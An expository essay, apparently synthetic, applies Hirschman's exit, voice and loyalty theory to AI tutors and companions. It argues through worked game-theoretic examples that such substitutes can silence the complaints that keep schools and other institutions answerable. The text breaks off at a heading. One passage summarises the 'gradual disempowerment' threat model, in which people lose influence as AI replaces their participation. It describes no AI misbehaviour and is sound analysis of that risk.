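# AI substitutes for human institutions and the loss of exit and voice as feedback

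## Exit, voice and loyalty, and the argument about AI

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how the people who run firms, public services, parties and states find out that something has gone wrong. He answered that they mostly find out because some of the people they serve leave and others complain. AI now offers cheap replacements for some of what tutors, counsellors, companions and civic go-betweens do, so people disappointed by an institution can use AI instead without leaving the institution or complaining. The worry is that the staff and managers of human institutions then lose the pressure that kept them answerable, and that the public gradually loses its influence over them.

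Suppose a pupil's maths teacher explains things badly. In the autumn, the parents write to the head of maths, raise the problem at parents' evening and ask to see the head teacher. Over the winter, they find an AI tutor that will go through each lesson again as slowly as the child likes, and they stop complaining. The child's marks recover. The school keeps the pupil and the funding, but it no longer receives the parents' complaints. The marks that might have revealed the poor teaching now partly measure the tutor's help, and the other twenty-nine children in the class still have the same teacher.

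The parents are acting reasonably, since complaining takes time and may achieve nothing. Hirschman (1980), in an essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, compared pressing for a public policy to paying for a public good. Because everyone enjoys the result, each person has a reason to leave the effort to somebody else. A family could spend its evenings on a letter that gets the teacher some training and helps thirty children, but the tutor helps their own child the same night.

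### How managers learn of a lapse

Hirschman assumes in his first chapter that every organisation slips from time to time, often for accidental reasons. A good school appoints a bad teacher, or a well-run clinic lets its waiting list grow. The book covers only lapses that managers could fix if they turned their attention to them. For that to happen, someone in charge has to find out about the lapse and have a reason to act on it.

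Exit means ceasing to use a service or leaving an organisation. Customers stop buying, members resign, and parents move a child to another school. Takings or numbers then fall, and managers look for the cause. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaint, proposal, protest or vote. In the book, it ranges "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and favours voice. Parents who are fond of a school, for example, will keep their child there through a bad year and argue with the governors. A later dictionary entry, Hirschman's *Exit and voice* (2008), defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication.

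A head teacher can learn from falling enrolment that something is wrong, but a parent's letter can identify the teacher, the topic and when the problem began. In the 1980 essay, Hirschman contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with the "bareness and blankness" of silent exit, and argued that the difference matters most where the supplier does not yet know how to do the job well. The essay's example is day care for small children, where demand arose before anyone had much idea how to satisfy it, parents found quality hard to judge, and there were no clear standards. Hirschman argued that the institutional problem in such a case is to educate the producer as well as protect the consumer. He thought the same was true of much of education and health care, and advised patients with a vague complaint about body or mind not to leave their doctor or psychiatrist at the first disappointment,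 but to stay and help them work it out.

That class includes teaching and counselling, two services for which AI now offers a substitute. If Hirschman was right about them, losing a complaint does more harm in these services than losing a customer. A grocer can learn most of what there is to know about bad oranges from the ones left unsold, but a school cannot learn much about bad teaching from a student's departure, and in the example the student has not left.

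Drawing on the political scientist Stein Rokkan, Hirschman wrote that every organisation needs a minimum of exit and of voice for its managers to know how it is performing. It also has a maximum for each, beyond which departures break it up or protest disrupts it. The essay gives no way of measuring either limit. A fall in complaints is not in itself evidence of harm. A school that receives more letters than its office can handle might run better with half as many. Harm begins only when complaints fall below the number the head teacher needs to notice a lapse, and nobody has worked out where that point lies for a school or a clinic.

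### Leaving and complaining are separate choices

Hirschman often wrote as if a dissatisfied person had to pick between exit and voice. The political theorist Brian Barry (1974), in a *Review Article* on the book, objected that there are two decisions here. One is whether to leave or stay, the other whether to speak or keep quiet, and any answer to one can go with any answer to the other. That makes four possible responses:

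| | Keeps quiet | Complains |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves** | The parents move the child to another school and give no reason | The parents move the child and tell the governors why |
| **Stays** | The child remains in the class and the parents put up with it | The child remains in the class and the parents press the school to act |

In his dictionary entry, Hirschman accepts the point at least in part, writing that exit and voice are "not mutually exclusive". Barry also objected to loyalty, which he thought Hirschman could invoke to explain almost any outcome. Some political scientists who later turned the theory into a formal game redefined loyalty as staying and accepting the loss, with or without any attachment.

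Hirschman's original pair leaves out the bottom left-hand response, which is to stay without complaining, or *silent non-exit*. This is a problem for anyone who relies on feedback, because a head teacher can't tell a resigned family from a contented one. Silent non-exit usually has a limit, though. The child goes on learning little, the parents grow more worried, and eventually they write to the school or leave. An AI tutor can remove that limit. If it teaches the child what the school doesn't, the parents' worry stops growing, and they can keep quiet for the whole of the child's schooling.

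### What counts as replacing an institution

The family no longer depends on the school's lessons, though the child is still enrolled. This can be called *partial exit*, in which people rely on a substitute but stay on the school roll, the patient list or the tax register, so the institution keeps its income. Full exit shows up in the accounts even when people leave silently, but partial exit may not show up anywhere. Families who could pay a private tutor could do this long before AI, which has made it cheaper.

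Not every use of AI is a withdrawal, however, and the argument depends on keeping three uses apart.

- *Substitution* is using AI in place of a human service that one would otherwise have used.
- *Addition* is using AI alongside the human service, as when a pupil checks homework with a chatbot and still takes the hard questions to the teacher.
- *First-time access* is getting help where there was none before, as when a child whose family could never have paid for a tutor now has something like one.

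Only substitution removes a user whose exit or voice once carried information. Using AI in addition to a human service can leave existing complaints unchanged. First-time access may even produce new complaints, since a child who has finally had fractions explained properly can more easily see that the teacher does not explain them. The effect also depends on which human service the AI replaces. A family that stops relying on the class teacher exits only partially, while one that cancels a private tutor exits fully, and the tutor loses fees that week.

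Surveys show a great deal of use but give little information about which kind it is. The Pew Research Center polled 1,458 US teenagers and their parents in the autumn of 2025, and *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reported that 54% of the teenagers used AI to help with schoolwork. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) mentions solving maths problems among the uses and gives a Pew figure of 26% for 2024, though that was for ChatGPT alone. In a US poll by YouGov, 34% of parents with children under 18 had used AI to help with homework.

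Children who struggle with maths appear to use AI somewhat more for schoolwork. Education Week (2026) reported a nationally representative US survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 55% of children who found maths hard used it weekly for schoolwork, compared with 46% of those who did not. This fits the story of the kitchen laptop only loosely, because the nine-point gap is modest and finding maths hard is different from having a poor teacher. These figures also don't show what the children would have done without AI or whether their parents had stopped writing to the school.

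An AI tutor can fall well short of a good human tutor and still be enough to stop families complaining to the school. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) describes teaching maths with AI as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. For many families, though, the alternative is a weak lesson and a complaint that may go nowhere. The study has different implications for the UK government's plan to roll out AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) mentions this plan, along with the researchers' warning that the evidence for such tools is lacking. Presumably few of those pupils have a private tutor to give up, so the scheme would mostly add to their existing teaching or give them tutoring for the first time, and the question is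 whether it teaches them anything.

### Gradual disempowerment

All this might contribute to a larger feared outcome, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover by machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI weakens both. Losing influence in one system then makes it harder to defend influence in the others, until the loss is effectively irreversible. Most of their argument concerns work, but they also observe that AI can supply mentorship, therapy and educational support on a scale no human providers could match, and that people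 have strong reasons to use it even where each conversation is worse than one with a human being. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including theirs, and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption both share.

### The argument in six premises

Hirschman's theory suggests a narrower route to the same destination, one that runs through the users of institutions rather than their workers. No published study appears to test it from end to end. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

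1. **AI replaces some of the use that people make of human institutions.** The parents who wanted better teaching from the school now get it from software.
2. **The withdrawal costs the institution little.** The school's funding follows its roll, and the child's name is still on it.
3. **Those who withdraw include the institution's most effective critics.** These are the parents who knew what was wrong, and whom to write to.
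4. **Cheaper complaint through AI does not make up the loss.** The same software could draft a letter to the governors in seconds, but the family no longer has much reason to send one, and governors may learn little from a flood of letters that took nobody any trouble.
5. **With less feedback, the institution gets worse, or less answerable, for those who still need it.** The other twenty-nine children are the ones who pay.
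6. **The AI substitute is not equally answerable to its users.** Parents can question a head teacher at a meeting and vote for the politicians who fund the school. They have no comparable hold on the company that runs the tutor.

*Conclusion:* people lose influence over the functions that these institutions used to perform for them, such as teaching, counsel and representation.

The claims about replacement, who withdraws and easy complaint (premises 1, 3 and 4) are empirical. Researchers could settle them by following families over several years and recording who takes up AI, who had complained before, and who goes on complaining afterwards. Hirschman had a theory about who withdraws. Richard Simmons, reviewing a five-year panel study of British citizens by Keith Dowding and Peter John, summarised Hirschman as holding that easier exit from public services would take away the richest and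 most articulate users, and that the services would then deteriorate.

But Hirschman also gave a reason to doubt that every such critic will fall silent. The protests of 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, persuaded him that he had been wrong to treat voice as always a burden. He came to think that when the public interest is at stake, some people sometimes find taking part rewarding in itself. Such a parent may keep writing to the school long after the AI tutor has solved their own child's problem. Again, one would have to count these parents to know how many there are.

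The claims that withdrawal costs an institution little and that less feedback makes it worse (premises 2 and 5) are mainly theoretical, because each depends on a view of what institutions respond to. If they respond to income, the low cost of partial exit follows almost directly from the funding rule. If a head teacher cares more about reputation or professional pride, a family's loss of faith could hurt even when it costs the school nothing, provided the head finds out. The claim about decline matters more to the argument and is harder to establish. It requires that complaints kept up quality in ways that inspectors, exam results and teachers' own standards would not have, and that feedback falls below Hirschman's unmeasured minimum. Evidence can still bear on it, because private schools and other older substitutes have long drawn users away from public services, and researchers can study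 the effects.

Premise 6 combines a factual question about what rights users have against an AI company with a judgement about how much control a service must give its users before it counts as answerable. People can drop an AI tutor far more easily than they can change schools, and on a simple view of markets that should make the company more attentive than the school was. Hirschman explained in 1970 how this can fail, under the heading "Competition as collusive behavior": when dissatisfied customers circulate among several equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none notices a problem. Whether the market for AI tutors and companions works like that is an open question. If users can hold the new providers to account, the conclusion would fail even if the other five premises were true, because people would have moved their influence from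 the school to the company without losing it.

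## How a ready substitute can silence complaint

In the 1960s, trucks carried peanuts some eight hundred miles from northern Nigeria to the ports, competing with a railway along the same route. A railway should have a clear advantage in carrying heavy, bulky cargo that far. Hirschman could find local reasons for the truckers' success, but he was puzzled that the railway's managers left glaring inefficiencies alone for years while they lost customers. His answer, in the fourth chapter of the 1970 book, was that losing customers cost the railway little, and that the customers who left were the ones who would otherwise have complained. Premises 2 and 3 come from this answer.

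### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman had gone to Nigeria to look at development projects. The projects he studied included the railway's modernisation and a 300-mile extension to Bornu (Hirschman 2016, a reissued chapter of *Development Projects Observed*).

In his explanation, the rail service declines, and the shippers who lose most from late freight are the angriest. Without trucks, they would have complained to the ministry and the newspapers, but in Nigeria they could send their goods by road and then had no reason to complain. The railway lost revenue, which would have alarmed the owners of a private firm, but its managers were fairly confident that the national treasury would cover the loss. The shippers who stayed with the trains either minded delays less or could not afford a truck. Reform would have been politically difficult, and nobody with much influence was demanding it.

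Neither exit nor voice worked. Exit failed because treasury support made lost revenue matter less to managers, and voice failed because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks. Hirschman thought that managers with such support would worry far more about a public that had no alternative and would "raise hell". He suggested that this was why public enterprise did so badly in transport and education, where it faced competition.

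The railway's later history supports the first half of the explanation better than the second. Koiki and Alade report in *Century after, NRC still running at a loss* that revenue covered about 40% of operating costs in 1978 and about 14% by 2004. Between 2016 and 2026, the federal government gave roughly 300 billion naira in direct funding to the corporation, which still runs at a loss. An organisation can evidently lose customers for decades without closing or recovering if someone else covers its losses.

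It is much harder to say whether the missing complaints contributed to the railway's decline. Hirschman did not count complaints before and after the trucks came, or show that the shippers who left had been the most vocal. The timing also fits his account poorly. The Conversation's *Nigeria wants to revamp its railway network*, by a historian of Nigerian railways, gives 1964 as the corporation's best financial year since independence, with a working surplus of about £2 million. The historian attributes the rapid decline that followed to ageing infrastructure, neglect and mismanagement. Hirschman's theory predicts neglect, but the civil war that began in 1967 could also have caused it. One rail expert whom Koiki and Alade interviewed points to the 1955 law that set up the corporation, which required fares that ordinary Nigerians could afford. A railway under that requirement might lose money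 even if its customers complained.

### When no exit is better than limited exit

Economists tend to assume that if full competition is good for customers, a little competition is better than none. Hirschman argued in his fifth chapter that a little can be worse than none when two conditions hold:

1. Exit does not push the organisation to recover, but it does draw off the members who care most about quality and are most likely to act.
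2. Those members could have made voice effective if they had been unable to leave.

The first condition usually doesn't hold in an ordinary competitive market. A bakery that loses its fussiest customers loses their money too, so the baker has to improve the bread or close. Hirschman thought such a firm did best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the owner by leaving early, while the inert ones keep paying long enough for the owner to fix the problem. In Nigeria the alert customers left, but because of the treasury's money, no one had to take the warning seriously.

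Preventing people from leaving an institution helps improve it only if their complaints reach someone who can act on them and has some reason to do so. Prisoners, for example, cannot leave, but that does not make prisons well run.

Hirschman's main example after the railway was schooling. If state schools get worse while private schools are available, the parents who care most about education start moving their children. Falling numbers may give the state schools some push to improve, but Hirschman thought this would matter far less than losing the parents who would have fought hardest. Economists have since measured how competition affects schools, which is relevant to his first condition. In the 1980 essay, Hirschman found the same reasoning among defenders of Britain's National Health Service, who opposed extending some of its benefits, such as cheaper medicines and laboratory tests, to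 people who chose private treatment. They knew the service had faults, and they wanted educated, vocal middle-class patients to stay in it as critics.

There is something unfair about asking a family to leave a child in a bad class so that the parents' letters will help the other twenty-nine. Hirschman's two conditions identify when the other children would gain, but not whether they are entitled to that gain at this child's expense.

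An AI tutor meets the first half of condition 1 more fully than a private school does, because partial exit costs the state school no funding. Condition 2 is doubtful. If the parents had kept writing, the head teacher might have arranged training for the maths teacher, or might have ignored the letters. If the letters would have been ignored, the other children have lost nothing because of the AI tutor.

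### The lazy monopoly

An organisation in this position can become what Hirschman called a *lazy monopoly*, a provider that survives comfortably because its most demanding users have left. Those users complain the most when standards slip, so a lazy monopolist is glad to see them go. A greedy monopolist, the kind people usually worry about, would hate to lose them because they will pay the most.

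His examples are mundane. Small-town shopkeepers can keep selling poor stock because the customers with cars drive somewhere better. Some electricity companies in poor countries lose their most demanding customers, who move away or buy generators after too many power cuts. In the United States, people who could afford to telephone or send a telegram did not have to fight for a better postal service. In each case, the people who could not afford the alternative were left with the bad service and had fewer allies in demanding a better one.

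Managers may find this arrangement restful. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of the book after fifty years, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa suggests that school officials might even welcome the quieter life they would have once complaining parents moved their children to private schools. Some rulers go further and help their critics leave. Hirschman noted in 1970 that Latin American governments had long encouraged political opponents to go into exile. In the later essay, he interpreted Cuba's unusually free emigration policy in a similar way. In his view, Fidel Castro wanted to limit dissent without creating an all-powerful secret police, so he let hundreds of thousands of unhappy Cubans go and accepted the loss of their skills.

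A head teacher could do something similar without any bad intent, by answering every complaint about the maths teacher with a recommendation for a good AI tutor, and the parents would probably be grateful.

Premise 2 can still fail in the longer run, because public money depends on politics. Well-off families who have bought their own alternative may come to resent also paying for the public one, and may vote for people who will cut its budget. Their departure would then cost the institution a good deal of money some years later. But the cut would not restore the lost feedback, because a head teacher can't tell from a smaller budget which teacher needs help.

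### How people lose the art of voice

In the third chapter of the book, Hirschman described a slower effect. He called voice an art and argued that an easy exit can cause it to atrophy. Complaining well takes more practice than leaving, which takes only one decision. A parent has to find out who decides on training, which governor will listen and whether other families have the same trouble, and then put the case without making an enemy of the teacher. People who have never complained successfully tend to underrate their chances, so they leave at the next disappointment and never find out that complaining might have worked.

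Hirschman was arguing against Milton Friedman, the economist who proposed school vouchers. Friedman had written that parents could express their views about schools directly by moving their children, and he had little patience with the "cumbrous political channels" otherwise open to them. Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might naively suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them". He wanted people to create such channels, use them and slowly improve them. The channels need to be used, because a parents' forum that nobody attends for three years will probably have no one to chair it in the fourth.

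A parent who complains in vain can still leave afterwards, so it makes sense to complain first if complaining has a real chance of working. Hirschman pictured a dissatisfied customer weighing that chance against the certainty of a better product elsewhere. Some invented figures show how an AI tutor changes the calculation. Suppose a parent thinks a letter has a one in five chance of getting the teacher some help, and would value better lessons at £500 over the year. The letter is then worth £100 to the family. Writing it takes an evening, which the parent values at £20, so the parent writes it.

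Now the family gets an AI tutor, which supplies most of what the lessons lack. The parent could still write, but better lessons would be worth only another £50 to this family. That makes the letter worth £10 to them, while the evening still costs £20. The letter is still worth just as much to the other twenty-nine children.

Evidence that exit drains voice in this way is suggestive at best. Hirschman's later essay cites J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. Provinces with little emigration had a high socialist vote and a militant labour movement, while those with high emigration had neither. Discontented people may have emigrated instead of protesting. But MacDonald attributed the difference to land tenure and other features of farming, which could have led people to organise in some provinces and leave in others.

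A 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, which Hirschman also discusses, casts further doubt on premise 3. John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents how they planned to deal with problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman put this down to segregated housing, which made it hard for Black residents to move. This fits the theory, since people who could not easily exit used their voice. But lower-status white residents were especially prone to leave, while higher-status ones often took political action as well. If education and standing help a person to complain effectively, some of the Columbus residents best placed to complain were staying to do so.

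### Who leaves first

Hirschman had a reason to expect demanding customers to leave first when quality falls. It depends on how falling quality differs from rising prices.

A hypothetical after-school maths club charges £40 a month. One family is particular about teaching and would pay up to £70 for the club. Another mainly wants somewhere safe for their child until six o'clock and would pay up to £45. A better club across town charges £60. The first family would pay up to £75 for that club, and the second up to £47.

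If the first club raises its fee to £50, the second family leaves, because the club now costs more than it is worth to that family. The particular family stays, because it still gets £20 more in value than it pays, compared with the £15 it would get at the better club.

Suppose instead that the fee stays at £40 and the teaching gets worse. The particular family now values the club at £45, down £25. The other family has barely noticed and values it at £43, down £2. The particular family would have put up with the higher fee, but it is the first to leave when quality drops, because by staying it would get only £5 more than it pays, compared with £15 across town.

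Hirschman called goods that behave like this *connoisseur goods*, and noted that they include much more than fine wine, education being one example. The result depends on the better club across town. Without it, the demanding family would still have had a reason to stay, and a strong reason to speak to whoever runs the first club. Hirschman was explicit that the most demanding customers leave quickly only when a substitute is better and more expensive. If the only substitute is cheaper and worse, they are the last to leave.

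This matters a great deal for AI because an AI tutor can be either kind of substitute. Suppose 100 families each pay a school £5 a week for extra maths lessons, and the school's budget covers the rest of the cost. Twenty of the families are demanding, and each sends the school four useful complaints a year. The other 80 each send one every four years. The school therefore receives 100 complaints a year, 80 of them from the demanding families.

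Let the school's lessons score 6 out of 10 for quality. Each point is worth £4 a week to a demanding family and £1 to the others. A family gains by switching when

value of a point × points gained > extra weekly price.

An AI tutor that scores 4 and costs £2 a week saves a family £3 but loses it two points. Demanding families value those two points at £8, so they stay. The other families value them at only £2 and would gain by switching. Suppose 20 of these other families have heard about the tutor and switch. A different AI tutor scores 8 and costs £10 a week. Demanding families value its two extra points at £8, which is more than the extra £5 they would pay, so all 20 demanding families switch. The other families value the extra points at only £2, so they stay.

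| AI tutor | Families who switch | Fees the school loses each week | Complaints it loses each year | Complaints left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper but worse | 20 of the other 80 | £100 | 5 | 95 |
| Dearer but better | The 20 demanding ones | £100 | 80 | 20 |

The school's accounts look the same in both cases, so a head teacher who watched only the fees would see a fifth of the families leave but could not tell whether the school had lost very little information or nearly all of it.

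The table assumes that everyone who switches stops complaining, and that every complaint reports something new. If half the demanding families kept writing, the second loss would be 40 letters. If their 80 letters concerned the same four problems, the head teacher could lose most of them and still hear about all four. The count is therefore an upper limit on what the school might fail to learn.

A substitute that is both cheaper and better falls outside Hirschman's cases. Suppose an AI tutor scored 8 and cost £2. Every family would gain by switching, the demanding ones by £11 a week and the others by £5. Who left first would depend on who heard about the tutor and who trusted it. Demanding parents would gain more, but they may also be the slowest to believe that software can teach. If 20 families switched at random, an average of four would be demanding, and the school would lose about 20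 complaints a year. If everyone eventually switched, nobody would be taking the school's lessons and it would lose all 100 complaints.

Which families switch to an AI tutor first depends on what it replaces. An AI tutor is cheaper than a private tutor and, according to evidence from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, less effective, so the families who are less particular about quality should be the first to give up their private tutors. A state school charges no fee, but trying to improve its poor lessons takes parents time and effort, and an AI tutor may be both better than those lessons and less trouble. Researchers cannot work out from theory alone who would switch first in that case, and will have to survey who uses AI tutors.

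Hirschman also expected the gap between the best services and the rest to widen, especially in societies with upward mobility. People who already have the best service have nothing better to move to, so they stay and defend its quality. Everyone below them can hope to move up, and those who care most about quality do. Parents at a city's most expensive school, for example, would keep complaining about weak teachers long after parents elsewhere had stopped.

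### Nobody leaves a public good altogether

Later in the book, Hirschman qualified his school example. A couple who move their daughter to a private school stop being customers of the state system, but they still live among the people it educates. Its former pupils will nurse them in hospital, sit on juries and vote in the same elections. Good public education benefits everyone in the country whether or not they use it, so nobody can leave it completely.

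Parents who see this should consider both which school is better today and how much worse the state school will become once they have gone, because they will have to live with the result. Hirschman noticed that, as a result, conscientious members may feel less free to leave such an institution as it gets worse. If they do leave, they still have a reason to criticise it from outside.

That reason may not be strong in practice. Parents at a private school can also leave the letters of complaint to somebody else, and they hear about the state school only second-hand, so their criticism soon goes out of date. A family with an AI tutor is much better placed to complain, because the child still brings home the exercise book, and the parents still meet the maths teacher at parents' evening and can vote for a parent governor. They know as much about the bad teaching as before, but their own child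 no longer suffers much from it.

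## When the power to leave makes complaint effective

In Hirschman's example, Nigerian shippers stopped complaining about the railway once they could hire trucks. Without the trucks, they might have complained for years without result, because the railway would have kept their freight however badly it treated them. Several political scientists have since argued that institutions have no reason to listen to people who cannot leave. If they are right, an AI tutor could make a school more attentive to parents by giving them an alternative.

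*Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021) frames the disagreement as two rival hypotheses about public health services. One is that patients complain less as they gain alternatives, and the other is that they complain less when they have no choice.

### The exit-voice game

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned the theory into a game between a citizen and a government. The government has taken something from the citizen, for example by raising a tax, and the citizen decides how to respond. The government could also be a school, and the citizen a family. Suppose the school has cut extra maths lessons that the family valued and spent the money on something else.

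The lost benefit has a value of 1, and three other quantities matter:

- *E* is what the family gets by leaving. Staying and accepting the loss is worth 0.
- *c* is the cost of complaining, which is always above 0.
- *L* is what the school gains by keeping the family, also above 0.

The family can leave, stay quietly or complain. If it complains, the school either restores the lessons or ignores the complaint. If the school ignores the complaint, the family can then leave or stay.

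| What happens | Family gets | School gets |
|---|---|---|
| Family leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Family stays quietly | 0 | 1 + L |
| Family complains, school yields | 1 − c | L |
| Family complains, school ignores it, family leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Family complains, school ignores it, family stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts with the last decision. A family that the school has ignored has already gone to the trouble of complaining, so it only compares E with 0 and leaves if E is above 0. Clark and colleagues say that a family with E above 0 has a credible exit threat.

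The school can predict what the family will do. If the family will stay, the school gets 1 + L by ignoring the complaint and only L by yielding, so it ignores the complaint. If the family will leave, the school gets 1 by ignoring the complaint and L by yielding. The school therefore yields only if E is above 0 and L is above 1. When L is above 1, the school depends on the family, meaning it would lose more if the family left than it gained by cutting the lessons.

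The family can work this out too. A complaint that will succeed is worth 1 − c, so the family complains if E is at most 1 − c and leaves if E is higher. If the complaint would fail, the family either leaves at once or stays without complaining.

Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people often decide whether to leave based on how likely voice is to be effective. Clark and colleagues think he had this backwards, because in their game voice works only if the person can credibly threaten to leave. They also point out that Hirschman accepted part of this view in the 1990s, when he wrote that an important customer's threat to leave could powerfully reinforce their voice.

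### A worked example

Suppose that complaining lowers the family's payoff by 0.3 and that keeping the family is worth 1.5 to the school. A successful complaint is then worth 0.7 to the family.

If the only other school is an hour away, leaving might be worth −0.2. The school knows the family would stay even if it ignored a complaint, so the family doesn't complain. If there is a decent school nearby, leaving might be worth 0.4. The family then complains, and the school gives in because it would rather give up 1 than lose 1.5. If the nearby school is excellent, leaving might be worth 0.8, and the family leaves without complaining.

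The last result is bad for the first school. It ends up with 1, when it would willingly have restored the lessons and had 1.5. It lost the family because complaining would have left the family 0.1 worse off than moving. A head teacher who understood this would make complaining easier. If the burden of complaining falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a successful complaint is worth 0.9 to the family, so it complains instead of leaving for 0.8.

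Making complaint easier does nothing if the school has a long waiting list. If keeping this family is worth only 0.8 to the school, it would rather lose the family than restore the lessons, so no complaint can succeed at any value of E.

| | Leaving is worth −0.2 | Leaving is worth 0.4 | Leaving is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3, L = 1.5 | Stays silent | Complains and wins | Leaves |
| c = 0.1, L = 1.5 | Stays silent | Complains and wins | Complains and wins |
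| c = 0.3, L = 0.8 | Stays silent | Leaves | Leaves |

Along the top row, as the alternative improves, the family first gains a voice and then loses it. Hirschman worried mostly about the right-hand end, where parents who could have forced a school to improve go elsewhere. Clark and colleagues agree that it is a tragedy when wealthy parents leave, but they think the left-hand end deserves at least as much attention.

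The table also suggests a limit on premise 4. AI that drafts letters may make complaining easier, but in this game that changes the outcome only for people who were about to leave an institution that needs them. The family an hour from the next school stays silent however easy the letter is to write.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

In a longer version of the game, Clark and colleagues let the government decide at the start whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on a citizen who could leave doesn't take it, because it would either lose the citizen or have to give the benefit back. The most powerful people therefore rarely need to complain. The article's example is the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

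A head teacher who receives few letters of complaint may be taking care not to upset families who could leave, or may be ignoring families who have no other option. Anyone testing the argument about AI would have to separate these cases, because complaints could fall whether people had gained or lost influence.

This kind of influence is also limited to people who can leave. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that relied on sophisticated technology and highly skilled people, who could take their skills elsewhere, but preyed on the general population.

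### When the family uses AI but stays enrolled

Clark and colleagues define exit broadly enough to include putting in less effort, and in their game the government loses L whenever someone exits. A family that uses an AI tutor but stays on the school roll doesn't fit the game, because the school loses nothing. Their article doesn't consider this kind of partial exit, but the game is easy to extend to it.

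Let P be what the family gets by using the tutor while remaining enrolled. A family that the school has ignored can now leave and get E, use the tutor and get P, or do neither and get 0. If P is above 0 and at least as large as E, it uses the tutor. The school then compares

ignoring the complaint: 1 + L  
yielding to it: L

The first is larger whatever the value of L. The school never yields, even if losing the family would be a disaster for it, because it knows the family won't leave.

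Leaving was worth 0.4 to the family with a decent school nearby. Before AI, the family complained, won, and ended up with 0.7. Once it has an AI tutor worth 0.6, it would rather use the tutor than move, so it can no longer credibly threaten to leave. It expects the school to ignore a complaint, so it doesn't make one and ends up with 0.6. The school's payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

So the family is slightly worse off because the tutor exists, even though nobody made it use the tutor. The family would do better if it could promise never to use the tutor, but the head teacher would have no reason to believe the promise, because the family would turn to the tutor once the school had ignored its letter.

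How much this matters depends on how good the tutor is. If it is worth 0.3, the family would still rather move, and its complaint works as before. If it is worth 0.8, the family does better than it could have by complaining. The family loses only when the tutor is worth between 0.4 and 0.7, but whenever it is worth 0.4 or more, the other children lose the lessons that a successful complaint would have restored.

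Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, found a similar pattern in a different model, of federations. States follow the common rules because the others will retaliate if they don't, and retaliation hurts everyone. A state that could do tolerably well outside the union may leave rather than go through with the retaliation, so the union must use milder punishments and gets less compliance. Exit options help only if they are better than membership of a thriving union. Middling ones lower everyone's payoff, and Bednar concludes that states with such options should agree to make leaving as unattractive as possible.

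The claim that the school never yields assumes that it loses nothing from partial exit. If it loses something when a family turns to AI, it will yield once that loss is greater than 1, the value of what it gained by cutting the lessons. A counselling service that charges by the session loses most of its income from a client who switches to a chatbot, so partial exit is nearly the same as leaving. A school funded by enrolment might lose some goodwill and a few volunteers, and it might even gain if the AI tutor improves its exam results.

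The school may also not know which families would really leave. Clark and colleagues show that this kind of ignorance can protect people with no exit, since a government that can't tell them apart from people with one may yield to both. In the extended game, suppose that every family complains and that a share *s* of them would actually leave if ignored. By ignoring a complaint the school can expect 1 + (1 − s)L, so it yields only if

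s × L > 1.

When L is 1.5, complaints are effective only if more than two thirds of the families are ready to leave. As AI tutors spread, a smaller share are ready to leave, and the school may start to ignore families who have no tutor and mean what they say. Parents with an AI tutor would benefit from not mentioning it at parents' evening.

### Organising before bargaining

One family can rarely put much pressure on a school by threatening to leave. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) starts before members put any pressure on an organisation, when they have to decide whether to organise.

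In this model the members and their leaders divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leaders get *b*, which together come to less than 1, so both sides can gain if the members stay. Members who haven't organised have to take whatever the leaders offer, and the leaders offer them exactly *a*, just enough to keep them. Members who have organised, at a cost of *w*, can bargain. Each side then gets what leaving would have given it plus half of what is left over, which makes the members' share

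(1 + a − b) / 2.

Organising is worthwhile if this share, less the cost of organising, is more than *a*. That works out as

w < (1 − a − b) / 2.

A better exit option therefore gets organised members a larger share, but it also makes members less likely to organise, because there is less left to bargain over.

Suppose organising reduces the members' payoff by 0.2, and leaders get 0.2 if the members leave. If leaving is worth 0.3 to the members, they organise and bargain for 0.55, which leaves them with 0.35. If a better alternative raises the value of leaving to 0.45, organising would leave them with only 0.425, so they don't organise, and the leaders offer 0.45. The members are better off than before, but the organisation treats them worse, giving them 0.45 instead of 0.55. Anyone who depended on that treatment and had no alternative would lose. Gehlbach's model leaves out such people because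 it assumes that all members are identical, but twenty-nine people in the maths class are in that position.

The less leaders would lose if people left, the less people can gain by organising against them. Gehlbach suggests this partly explains why many Russian workers in the 1990s put up with months of unpaid wages. The arrears were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if workers left. Partial exit puts a school in a similar position.

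Gehlbach's model also helps with Barry's objection to loyalty by separating two kinds. Some loyal members find it painful to leave. They may speak up more, but the leaders can also offer them less, so they end up worse off. Others feel a duty to fight for the organisation, which makes organising less of a burden, and they can end up better off. Parents who would hate to take their child away from her friends have the first kind. An AI tutor lets them avoid moving her, but the school remains just as free to serve them poorly.

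### Giving everyone an exit

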